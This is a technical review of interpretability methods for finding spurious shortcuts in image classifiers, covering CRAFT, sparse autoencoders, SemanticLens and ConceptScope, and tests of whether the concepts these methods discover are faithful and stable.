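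Delzer and Bender had mixed results when they used SpRAy to work out which images contained a cue. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in the rarest combination of class and cue. They tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and clustering algorithms. Some datasets never separated satisfactorily, and others did so only after extensive tuning. Gender in celebrity photographs was especially hard because it consists of many small features. They knew what they were looking for and could recognise a good clustering, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce their results.

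### Splitting activations into parts

Clustering puts each heatmap in one group, but most pictures contain several concepts. ACE, an early discovery method, therefore works on pieces of images. According to *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), ACE cuts the images of a class into segments, surrounds each segment with a filler colour, runs it through the network and clusters the resulting activations. It then discards clusters that look like outliers, including any found in only one image. The filler may distort the activations, and discarding outliers could remove a rare shortcut.

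Fel and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, uses plain rectangular crops and allows each crop to contain several concepts. The activations of n crops form a table A, with one row per crop. CRAFT looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. As an invented example, suppose the concepts are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and a crop has activations (2, 3, 7). The crop is then 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 1), so its row of U is (2, 3). Because concepts can't cancel each other out, each one tends to correspond to something visible in the crop. If a concept still looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the most of it and repeats the procedure at an earlier layer.

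CRAFT also estimates whether the model uses each concept. It multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the altered activations through the rest of the network and records the class score Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

S(i) = E[Var(Y | all other multipliers)] / Var(Y),

the share of the variation in the score that involves concept i, alone or in combination with others. An unused concept scores 0. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score changed faster with this ranking than with a TCAV ranking.

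The concepts for "chain saw" included the engine and blade but also a human head, jeans and tree trunks. A network that mistook an astronaut on the moon for a shovel relied mainly on concepts that looked like dirt and ski trousers.

Fel and colleagues tested whether concept-based explanations help people predict a model's decisions on new images. For a husky-versus-wolf classifier with a known bias, participants averaged 94% with CRAFT, 71% with ACE and 62% with no explanation. On a harder task, telling red foxes from kit foxes, they averaged 52% with CRAFT and 60% with no explanation. CRAFT is therefore useful for some biases, but a plausible set of concepts can make people worse at predicting a model's decisions.

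### How a sparse autoencoder works

CRAFT usually examines one class at a time and requires non-negative activations, which rules out the raw embeddings of most vision transformers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single dictionary for a whole encoder and accepts embeddings with positive or negative values. The dictionary has far more entries than an embedding has dimensions, but the SAE can use only a few entries for each embedding. A latent is one entry together with its activation, which measures how strongly the entry is present in the embedding.

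An SAE has its own small encoder and decoder. For an embedding z, they compute

f = ReLU(Ez) and ẑ = Df,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f lists the activations and the columns of D are the dictionary entries. Most versions also add constants, called biases. Training adjusts E and D to minimise

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ|f(i)|.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

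The table works through the embedding z = (4, 3) with three invented latents.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU | After TopK (k = 1) | Dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 5 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |

With ReLU, the reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5, 3). The squared error is 1, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 5) = 0.6, so the loss is 1.6. Further training would reduce the unnecessary activity of latent 1.

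The TopK rule keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it enforces sparsity without a penalty term. With k = 1, only latent 3 remains, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) reconstructs (4, 3) exactly. The developer chooses how many latents may be active instead of searching for a suitable λ, but that limit is the same for a simple image and a crowded one.

The example also shows how an SAE can merge two concepts. Four units of latent 1 and three of latent 2 would reconstruct (4, 3) just as well, but with a penalty of 0.7 instead of 0.5. If two things nearly always appear together, such as a collapsed lung and a chest drain, giving the pair its own latent lowers the penalty. An auditor would then find one latent for both, with no sign that one is the disease and the other a shortcut.

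Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with ReLU on CLIP embeddings of about 1.28 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The training needs no labels, and the embeddings can come from a frozen encoder. Each embedding had 1,024 numbers, and the SAE's dictionary had 32,768 entries, called latents. The SAE processes each image patch separately, so a latent's activations roughly show where its concept appears, and their average over the patches gives a score for the image. Choi and Lim discarded latents that were never strongly active or were active on too many images, which left 3,103.

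### Giving a latent a name

An SAE's latents are numbered but not named, so an auditor doesn't yet know what latent 3 represents. The usual first step is to look at the images that activate it most. Suppose these all show seriously ill patients lying in hospital beds. A person or a language model might reasonably name the latent "severe illness". But if its average activation is 4.0 for ill patients in beds, 3.9 for healthy volunteers in beds and 0.2 for ill patients standing up (invented numbers), it represents the bed. An auditor who trusted the name would mistake a possible shortcut for medical evidence.

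The top-activating images can't show whether a latent responds to the bed or the illness when the two almost always occur together. The auditor needs pictures that contain one without the other. The auditor also needs some images with middling activations, since a latent can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. Determining whether a latent has a single meaning requires separate tests.

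Text matching can name directions automatically. CLIP puts images and phrases in the same space, so an auditor can compare a CLIP direction with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and choose the closest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* for directions they find by factorising CLIP's image embeddings. They rotate the directions until each image has large values on only a few, then list the descriptions that score highest on each direction. They also warn that noise can produce directions that look meaningful.

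An encoder trained without text, such as DINOv3, can't embed phrases, so the auditor can pass the latent's top images through CLIP and compare those embeddings with CLIP's embeddings of the phrases. The name then depends on CLIP as well as on the encoder under audit, and a subtle feature that CLIP doesn't represent will be named after something else in the pictures. The list of phrases also limits the result. If it contains "severe illness" but not "hospital bed", the closest phrase may well be the wrong name.

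A language model that accepts images can name a concept without choosing from a list. Choi and Lim gave GPT-4o the five top images for each latent, with everything outside the active region darkened, and asked for the shared concept in two or three words. Naming all 3,103 latents cost about $7. They then repeated the naming with another model, LLaVA-NeXT. The cosine similarity between the two models' names averaged 0.75 in CLIP's text embedding space. The pairs ranged from identical ("curtains") to quite different ("textured" and "knitted fringe"). Agreement shows that the names are repeatable but not that they are correct, because both models received the same five images and could make the same mistake.

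### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, turned text matching into a search engine for a model's components. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, embeds the crops with a CLIP-type model and averages the results. About 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. A user types a phrase, and SemanticLens ranks the neurons by

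similarity to the phrase − similarity to an empty phrase.

Subtracting the empty phrase's score from each listed phrase's score removes similarity that has nothing to do with the phrase's meaning. A neuron that scores no higher on any listed phrase than on the empty one stays unnamed, which marks it for manual inspection. A version of relevance propagation then estimates how much each neuron contributes to a decision.

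The main test used ResNet50v2, a network trained on ImageNet. A search for "person" returned neurons that responded to hijabs and to dark skin, and the dark-skin neuron contributed to the class "steel drum". Searches can also reveal gaps, as when no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford.

For the class "ox", several important neurons matched none of the listed phrases. Manual inspection linked them to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which tend to appear in ImageNet's ox pictures. Dreyer and colleagues then generated images with no ox in them and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox pictures. They measured the AUC, the probability that a real ox picture scores higher than a generated one. It was above 0.98 for pictures showing only an Indian person, only a palm tree or only a cart. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among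 the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. The cues therefore affect the decision, although mostly in combination. In a wider check, all 26 other classes relied on some spurious or background concepts.

The names still need checking, because the neuron labelled "Indian person" might respond to clothing or farm work, and the top images alone would not be enough to tell. The paper also describes neuron 179 in one layer as "long fur" in one passage and "Indian person" in another, so the neuron may have two roles or one of the numbers may be wrong.

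The team also audited a melanoma classifier, using a CLIP model trained on skin images. They found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, and separately retrained the network on images with artificial artefacts. Both repairs improved accuracy on images without artefacts, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma. After the removal, however, a red tint still lowered accuracy on the other images by more than 20%, and only retraining greatly reduced this effect. Evidently, neurons other than those SemanticLens had matched to the artefacts also encoded them.

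SemanticLens depends on neurons having reasonably clear meanings. Dreyer and colleagues found that neurons in vision transformers had less clear meanings than those in the older ResNet design. They note that SemanticLens can search sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in the same way, which is probably the better choice for a transformer.

### ConceptScope

ConceptScope, released in October 2025, applies an SAE to a dataset rather than to a trained classifier. For each class, it sorts the latents into target concepts, which help identify the class, and context concepts, which merely appear with it. A bias concept is a context concept that is unusually strong in that class. In a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach, the shell is a target concept and the sand is a context concept. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show a beach, so sand is also a bias concept for that class.

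To separate target from context, ConceptScope uses the latent's activation map to hide the concept or to hide everything else. It then measures how well the picture still matches the class name in CLIP:

necessity = match with whole image / match with concept hidden,

sufficiency = match with only the concept / match with whole image.

The alignment score is the average of necessity and sufficiency. In one of Choi and Lim's examples, a picture of a freight car has a match score of 0.25. Hiding the "freight train" region lowers the score to 0.20, and keeping only that region raises it to 0.27. Necessity is therefore 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, sufficiency is 0.27 / 0.25 = 1.08, and the alignment score is about 1.17. ConceptScope averages such ratios over up to 128 images and compares the result with the scores of the class's other concepts. It classifies "freight train" as a target concept, and railway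 tracks and graffiti as context concepts. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

Relying on CLIP's scores could build CLIP's own biases into the result. Choi and Lim tested for this by pasting albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP matched "albatross" slightly better to the ocean pictures (0.281) than to the forest pictures (0.252). But the alignment score for "ocean" stayed below 0.9 on both backgrounds, while "seabird" scored above 1, so ConceptScope still classed the ocean as context.

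The researchers tested discovery on datasets with known biases. ConceptScope retrieved the ten test images on which a bias concept was most active, and the researchers counted how many contained the true biased attribute. The score was 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, matching the two best earlier methods. On three versions of NICO++, a harder dataset with more kinds of background, it was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. ConceptScope needs no classifier, while the earlier methods look for groups of images that a trained classifier gets wrong.

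It also found biases that no one had annotated. In ImageNet, necklaces often appeared with mannequins, and East Asian cultural settings with bridegrooms. In SUN397, a scene dataset, ice rinks were associated with New York City. It found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, though this number depends partly on the cut-off, and the associations are only candidate shortcuts.

Choi and Lim checked the latents against human labels in six datasets. The latents' average F1 score, which falls with missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for captions from LLaVA-NeXT. The latents scored lower on textures (0.57) and facial emotions (0.55). The researchers used labelled examples to choose the best available latent for each concept, so these scores don't measure whether an auditor starting from the automatic names would have picked the same one.

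### What each method needs

The methods differ most in how much access to the model they require.

| Method | Images and labels | Access to the audited model | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Audit images; no cue labels | Weights, for a backward pass from the decision | No |
| CRAFT | Images the model assigns to a class; no concept labels | Activations, and the layers after them to measure importance; gradients optional, for locating concepts | No |
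| SAE | A large image collection; no labels | Embeddings only | Only for naming by text |
| SemanticLens | Images that activate each neuron; a list of phrases to name neurons | Activations, and weights for a backward pass to measure relevance | Yes |
| ConceptScope | A dataset with class labels | None; uses CLIP and an SAE | Yes |

An auditor who can only request embeddings from a company's server can still train an SAE on them, but can't compute heatmaps or trace a decision back to a neuron. ConceptScope requires the training data instead, which the company may be no more willing to share.

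The text encoder also has to suit the images. Dreyer and colleagues used one trained on skin lesions for their melanoma audit. For medical audits, Choi and Lim recommend training the SAE on medical images, using a more suitable encoder, or both. A hospital with a few thousand scans may not have enough data for either, in which case SpRAy or CRAFT would be easier to apply.

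## Whether discovered concepts can be trusted

An automatic name such as "chest drain" is only a guess about what a latent responds to. If the guess is right, the latent should be active on most images with a drain and on few others. Adding a drain to an image should activate the latent, but other changes should not. A latent with random weights should fail these tests. An auditor who wants to explain a diagnosis also needs evidence that the latent contributes to it. SAEs often do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

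### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several latents. It might represent rulers in skin photographs with separate latents for metal rulers, paper rulers and rulers at the edge of the frame. Splitting can hide a shortcut from an auditor who ranks latents by their effect. In a hypothetical example, rulers raise a melanoma score by 5 points, spread evenly over ten latents, and a single latent for irregular borders raises it by 1 point. Turning off any one ruler latent would lower the score by only 0.5 points, so all ten would rank below irregular borders, although rulers together have five times the effect.

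In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stops responding to cases that a more specialised latent covers. A "ruler" latent might be active on most rulers but not on a ruler beside a dark mole, because another latent represents that combination. An auditor who used the "ruler" latent to find all photographs with rulers would then miss the ones where the link with melanoma is probably strongest.

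The specialised latent may also activate on inputs outside the general latent's category. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined an SAE trained on a language model. Its latent for text fragments beginning with "s" missed 682 of them, and 306 of these activated a latent for "st" instead. But the "st" latent was also active on fragments such as "estanding", which do not begin with "s". An auditor who looks only for narrower versions of a latent may therefore not find all the cases that latent misses.

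In feature composition, a single latent merges concepts that tend to occur together, such as a collapsed lung and a chest drain. Turning off that latent would remove the medical evidence (the collapsed lung) along with the shortcut (the drain). Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a similar mixture in an SAE trained on everyday scenes. The top four images for the latent that best matched the label "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball.

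### Matching latents to human labels

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs on two human-labelled datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. The researchers treated each latent as either active or inactive on an image and used the F1 score to measure how well this matched the label.

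To allow for splitting, they also matched each label to a small group of latents, which counts as active if any member is active. The procedure first picks the latent that best fits the label. It then sets aside the labelled images that this latent covers and picks the latent that best fits the rest, repeating this step until another latent no longer improves the group's F1 score.

For example, suppose four photographs contain a ruler. Latent A is active on two of them and nowhere else, so its F1 score is 0.67. Latent B is active on the other two and on one photograph without a ruler, so its F1 score is 0.57. Grouped together, A and B detect all four rulers with one false alarm, for an F1 score of 0.89. An auditor who considered only single latents would conclude that the SAE represents rulers rather poorly.

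Groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. Choosing the latents with the best individual scores worked badly because they tended to cover the same images. For one SAE trained on COCO, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.08 with a dictionary of 256 entries and 0.16 with 2,048, while the step-by-step procedure scored 0.34 and 0.40. Klotz and colleagues had already subtracted an untrained SAE's score from these figures, because a larger dictionary gives more chances of a coincidental match.

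The latents for "orange upperparts" retrieved birds with orange underparts, so they had captured the colour but not its position. Other mismatches came from the labels, which were wrong for some birds with striped breasts. None of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, probably because the SAE's training data had too few such birds for it to learn a suitable latent. An SAE could miss a rare shortcut for the same reason.

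### Changing one attribute at a time

A good match can still come from a correlated cue, as the tennis example shows. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. They edited birds by changing a feature, such as making a solid breast spotted, and everyday scenes by removing an object. Filtering left 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

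Their measure, the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score or TAPAScore, checks whether the latents matched to an attribute respond to the edit. For each pair, the change is +1 if the matched group becomes active, −1 if it becomes inactive and 0 if it stays the same. Then

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute.

Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into spotted ones. The "spotted" group becomes active in 50 pairs and inactive in 5, an average change of +0.45. The "solid" group becomes inactive in 40 and active in 10, an average of −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75, out of a possible 2. When an edit only removes an object, the first term is zero and the highest possible score is 1.

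The researchers compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both, and the matching scores also dropped clearly. Three existing measures did less well. The monosemanticity score, which averages the similarity of the images that activate a latent, hardly changed. A measure based on predicting labels from latents separated trained from untrained SAEs on COCO but not on CUB. The third, which checks whether images keep the same nearest neighbours, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Only the researchers' own measures worked on both datasets. However, the first two existing measures were designed to judge individual latents, and the researchers averaged them over each whole SAE.

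The TAPAScore has its own sources of error. Reviewers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed and rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of such edits may be faulty. Groups matched to attributes that the edit should not have affected also changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but the rate for birds is still high enough to give an auditor reason to check individual latents.

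Among dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries, larger ones often matched the human labels better but responded less well to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 entries, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the match improved up to about 512 to 1,024 entries and then levelled off, and beyond that the TAPAScore fell for three of the four SAE designs. Across all the SAEs trained on scenes, those whose groups of latents matched the labels better did not tend to respond better to edits, and those whose single latents matched better tended to respond slightly worse.

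The decline was milder with DINOv2 embeddings, and for birds the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries, kept scoring higher up to the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries, but the best size probably depends on the amount and variety of data. Two designs reconstructed new bird images worse as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. ConceptScope's dictionary is far larger than any in this test, but its training set is also much larger and more varied.

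### Scoring a latent without labels

Many auditors have no labels for the concepts they hope to discover. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) adapts a label-free test from language model research. Its premise is that a good description of a latent should let someone predict where the latent is active.

The method divides each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and a vision-language model describes each square. A language model reads the descriptions for five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the activation in each square, and proposes a concept. It then receives descriptions of ten more images, five that strongly activate the latent and five chosen at random, and uses the proposed concept to predict the activation in every square. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.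 Shuffling the descriptions reduced the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the score depends on what the squares contain.

The researchers also gave the task to 16 people, using pictures instead of descriptions. The study covered two latents, which the language model had named "branches" and "water". The model scored 0.66 and 0.88, and the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, the correlation between the model's and participants' scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests some agreement with human judgement, but a study of two easily recognised latents is weak evidence about the thousands of others in a dictionary.

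Chiaburu and colleagues then evaluated 27 combinations of SAE design, image encoder and dataset. Every SAE reconstructed the embeddings well, explaining 89% to 99% of their variation, but the SAEs' average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The table shows the combination with the highest monosemanticity score and those with the lowest and highest autointerpretability scores.

| SAE, encoder and images | Variation explained | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
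|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, supervised vision transformer, birds | 96% | 0.106 | 0.16 |
| TopK, supervised vision transformer, birds | 95% | 0.058 | 0.02 |
| Matching pursuit, DINOv2, 100 ImageNet classes | 98% | 0.001 | 0.43 |

The SAE with the best autointerpretability score had one of the worst monosemanticity scores. Across all 27 combinations, the two measures did not correlate, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction quality or with measures of the dictionary's structure. Only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of those were in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. For example, SAEs with fewer active latents had more similar dictionary entries, although under the usual theory, SAEs should have both few active latents and entries that point in clearly different directions.

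These correlations call for caution. The share of active latents was nearly constant within each design, at about 50% for ReLU, 20% for TopK and 1% for matching pursuit, so any correlation with sparsity is close to a comparison of three designs. The ReLU SAEs, with half their latents active, are also hardly sparse, and their poor scores may not apply to better-tuned SAEs. Finally, a low autointerpretability score can result from a vague description of a square as well as from an unclear latent. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and note that newer models could work from the images directly. Even so, a high score on one of these measures clearly doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

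### Comparisons with random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on what it learns. They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Each data point was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. For each true direction f(i), they looked for the most similar dictionary entry d(j):

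recovery of f(i) = max over j of cos(f(i), d(j)).

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions, so good reconstruction gives an auditor little assurance that they have found a rare shortcut.

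Most of the paper concerns language models, where the true directions are unknown. The team trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE kept its random starting values. The table gives results for one design. "Concept accuracy" is how accurately a text's topic, sentiment or language can be classified from a single latent, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures how well changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

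| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Concept accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Language models could also describe the latents of the second version almost as well as those of the fully trained SAE (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

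The claim in the paper's summary that the random versions match trained SAEs is a little too strong. It relies on the best random version for each measure, and no single version does equally well on all of them. In 30 statistical comparisons per measure, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on concept accuracy, and in 20 on editing. Each random version also trained the parts that were not fixed. In the most successful one, the encoder was trained and the dictionary entries could still move somewhat.

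The evidence on images is much weaker. The team compared SAEs trained on four layers of CLIP with SAEs that had random weights. They selected latents active on fewer than 0.1% of images, displayed pictures that activated them to different degrees, and compared these by eye, without scores. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' tests are stronger evidence for vision, and their trained SAEs clearly outperformed the untrained one. However, their untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than the partly trained versions, which they did not test on images.

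### Stability across training runs and small changes

If an audit depends on a latent, a second SAE trained on the same embeddings should contain something similar. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting values among the known weaknesses of SAEs, citing Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Average scores can conceal this problem. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the variance explained by a fully trained SAE changed by only about 0.001 between three runs, but the three dictionaries could still have contained different latents.

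To check whether a latent is an accident of one training run, an auditor can train a second SAE and apply the recovery formula above, with the first SAE's dictionary entries in place of the true directions. A latent with a close counterpart in the second dictionary is less likely to be an accident. Its name could still be wrong, since both SAEs could merge the drain and the collapsed lung into one latent.

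Some SAEs are designed to be stable between runs. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced in 2025 for large vision models, build each dictionary entry as a weighted average of real embeddings. This keeps the entries close to the data and limits how much they can differ between runs, but the design gave poor results on a driving model.

A latent can also be unstable within one SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on language models, measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active when the text was reworded. It used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.51 and 0.50 (invented numbers). The third latent is active and the fourth is not, but a change of just over 0.01 in either score can swap them, even if the meaning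 of the text is the same.

Rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, were affected most. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the share that survived rewording from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three dictionary sizes. Changing the dictionary size had little effect. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction alone would have made the rare latents less reliable. Latents closest to the cut-off disappeared after rewording 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

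Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty for latents that were active on the original text but risked being outranked on the reworded one. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of rare latents that survived on new texts from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and made no real difference in a Gemma model.

The paper does not test images, where the equivalent change would be a slightly different crop or brightness. However, Klotz and colleagues found that raising k above 32 worsened the match between latents and human labels on both of their image datasets, which is consistent with the paper's result. An auditor using a TopK SAE can check a rare latent by making small changes to its top images and counting how often the latent stays active.

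### Whether the concepts account for the decision

Even a stable latent with the right name may have little to do with a model's decision. A faithful explanation should contain enough information to reproduce the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, propose a simple test of this called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. For each class, it computes

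predicted score = Σ (amount of concept k × importance of concept k)

and compares the result with the model's actual score. If an explanation for "fire engine" lists 2 units of "red" with importance 3 and 1 unit of "ladder" with importance 4, the predicted score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If the model's score is 14, the explanation has missed 4 points. SURF averages such errors over all classes and images. It also converts the scores to probabilities and measures how much probability the explanation puts on the wrong classes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

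Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two earlier measures on explanations whose quality they knew. They started with a perfect explanation, which used the model's own final-layer weights, then replaced its importance values with random ones, and finally replaced its concepts too. One earlier measure still gave a perfect result when the importance values were random, because it doesn't use them. Under the other, the perfect explanation chose the same class as the model for 9.0% of images, while the completely random one did so for 97.6%. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.86 with random importance values, and to 0.88 when the concepts were random too.

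They then tested seven discovery methods on a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes, allowing five concepts per class. An SAE was the most faithful, with a probability error of 0.195, meaning that about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. CRAFT's error was 0.878, even though its explanation gave the same top class as the model for 90.6% of images, so agreement on the top class can be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. In a model that estimates age from faces, the SAE's explanation differed from the model's estimate by an average of 3.67 years.

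The SAE's result is encouraging compared with the alternatives, but an auditor could still miss a shortcut in the part it fails to reproduce. The comparison may be unfair to CRAFT, because Fel and colleagues did not design its importance values as weights to multiply and add. CRAFT also finds its concepts using images of one class, whereas SURF applies them to images of every class. The test covers only the final layer, because in earlier layers the relation between concepts and output is not a simple sum.

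Kumar and Ahuja also question the common practice of deleting concepts in order of importance and watching the score fall, which Fel and colleagues had used to support CRAFT's rankings. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may change other concepts. It can also create embeddings unlike any a real image would produce, and the model's output for these may mean little. The same caution applies when an auditor turns off an SAE latent, which is a reason to confirm important results by editing the image itself.

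### Using imperfect latents

A latent can help an auditor find a fault even if it doesn't cleanly represent a single concept. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 embeddings of ten ImageNet classes and looked for latents that identified each class. Unlike Klotz and colleagues, they counted a group of latents as active only when all its members were active, so each added latent could exclude some unwanted images. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the best single latent in one ReLU SAE had an F1 score of 0.446, while a group of five reached 0.768. Each of the five also responded to other things, but the combination was fairly specific to the tench. When the researchers left the tench out of the SAE's training data, combinations of its latents could still partly detect the fish.

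Groups of latents were not always necessary. For 13 of the 15 concepts (ten image classes and five kinds of restaurant and shop review), ReLU SAEs gave their best result with several latents. But when the comparison included TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15.

A mixed latent is often enough to show an auditor what to test. If its top images contain rulers, pen marks and plasters, the auditor can label each of these separately and test whether adding or removing it changes the diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues' generated images served the same purpose for the class "ox". An auditor who gives the latent a wrong name loses only some time, because the later tests do not depend on the name.

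Failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the encoder doesn't represent it. In Klotz and colleagues' tests, linear probes on the original embeddings identified the labelled attributes far better than the matched latents from any of the SAEs did. An encoder can therefore contain a shortcut that a probe can detect but that no SAE latent captures well. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue should also test for it with a probe and an edited image.

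## Finding a shortcut nobody has named in advance

In a blind audit, nobody tells the auditor which shortcut to look for. A hospital that buys a finished model is in this position, and so is anyone who examines an encoder trained on millions of web images. Most demonstrations of audit methods are easier, because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves or already knew about it. Researchers who expect a hospital tag will readily notice it in a heatmap, where a blind auditor could easily overlook it.

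### A test with planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious cue they don't already know about. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To plant a shortcut, they added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, for example to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.

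They measured each model's reliance on the cue with a spurious score. The score is the share of images that the model moves into the cue's class when the cue is added, among images that lack the cue and that the model first assigns to other classes. If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.90. They classed models that scored above 0.85 as spurious, and models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class as normal. The spurious models depended on the cue almost completely, so they should have been easier to detect than most faulty models in real use.

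The researchers compared the two kinds of model using four heatmap methods, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They compared heatmaps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
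|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models on an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models on a tagged image | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.68 |

A higher value is better on the first measure and worse on the other two. The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. But heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the heatmap methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

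The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where an auditor has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. The two models' heatmaps did differ, however, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. That difference would not help an auditor much, because an untagged image has no tag to highlight and two normal models might also produce different heatmaps.

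When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. Its scores for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable when they tested only other concepts, such as clinical signs. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

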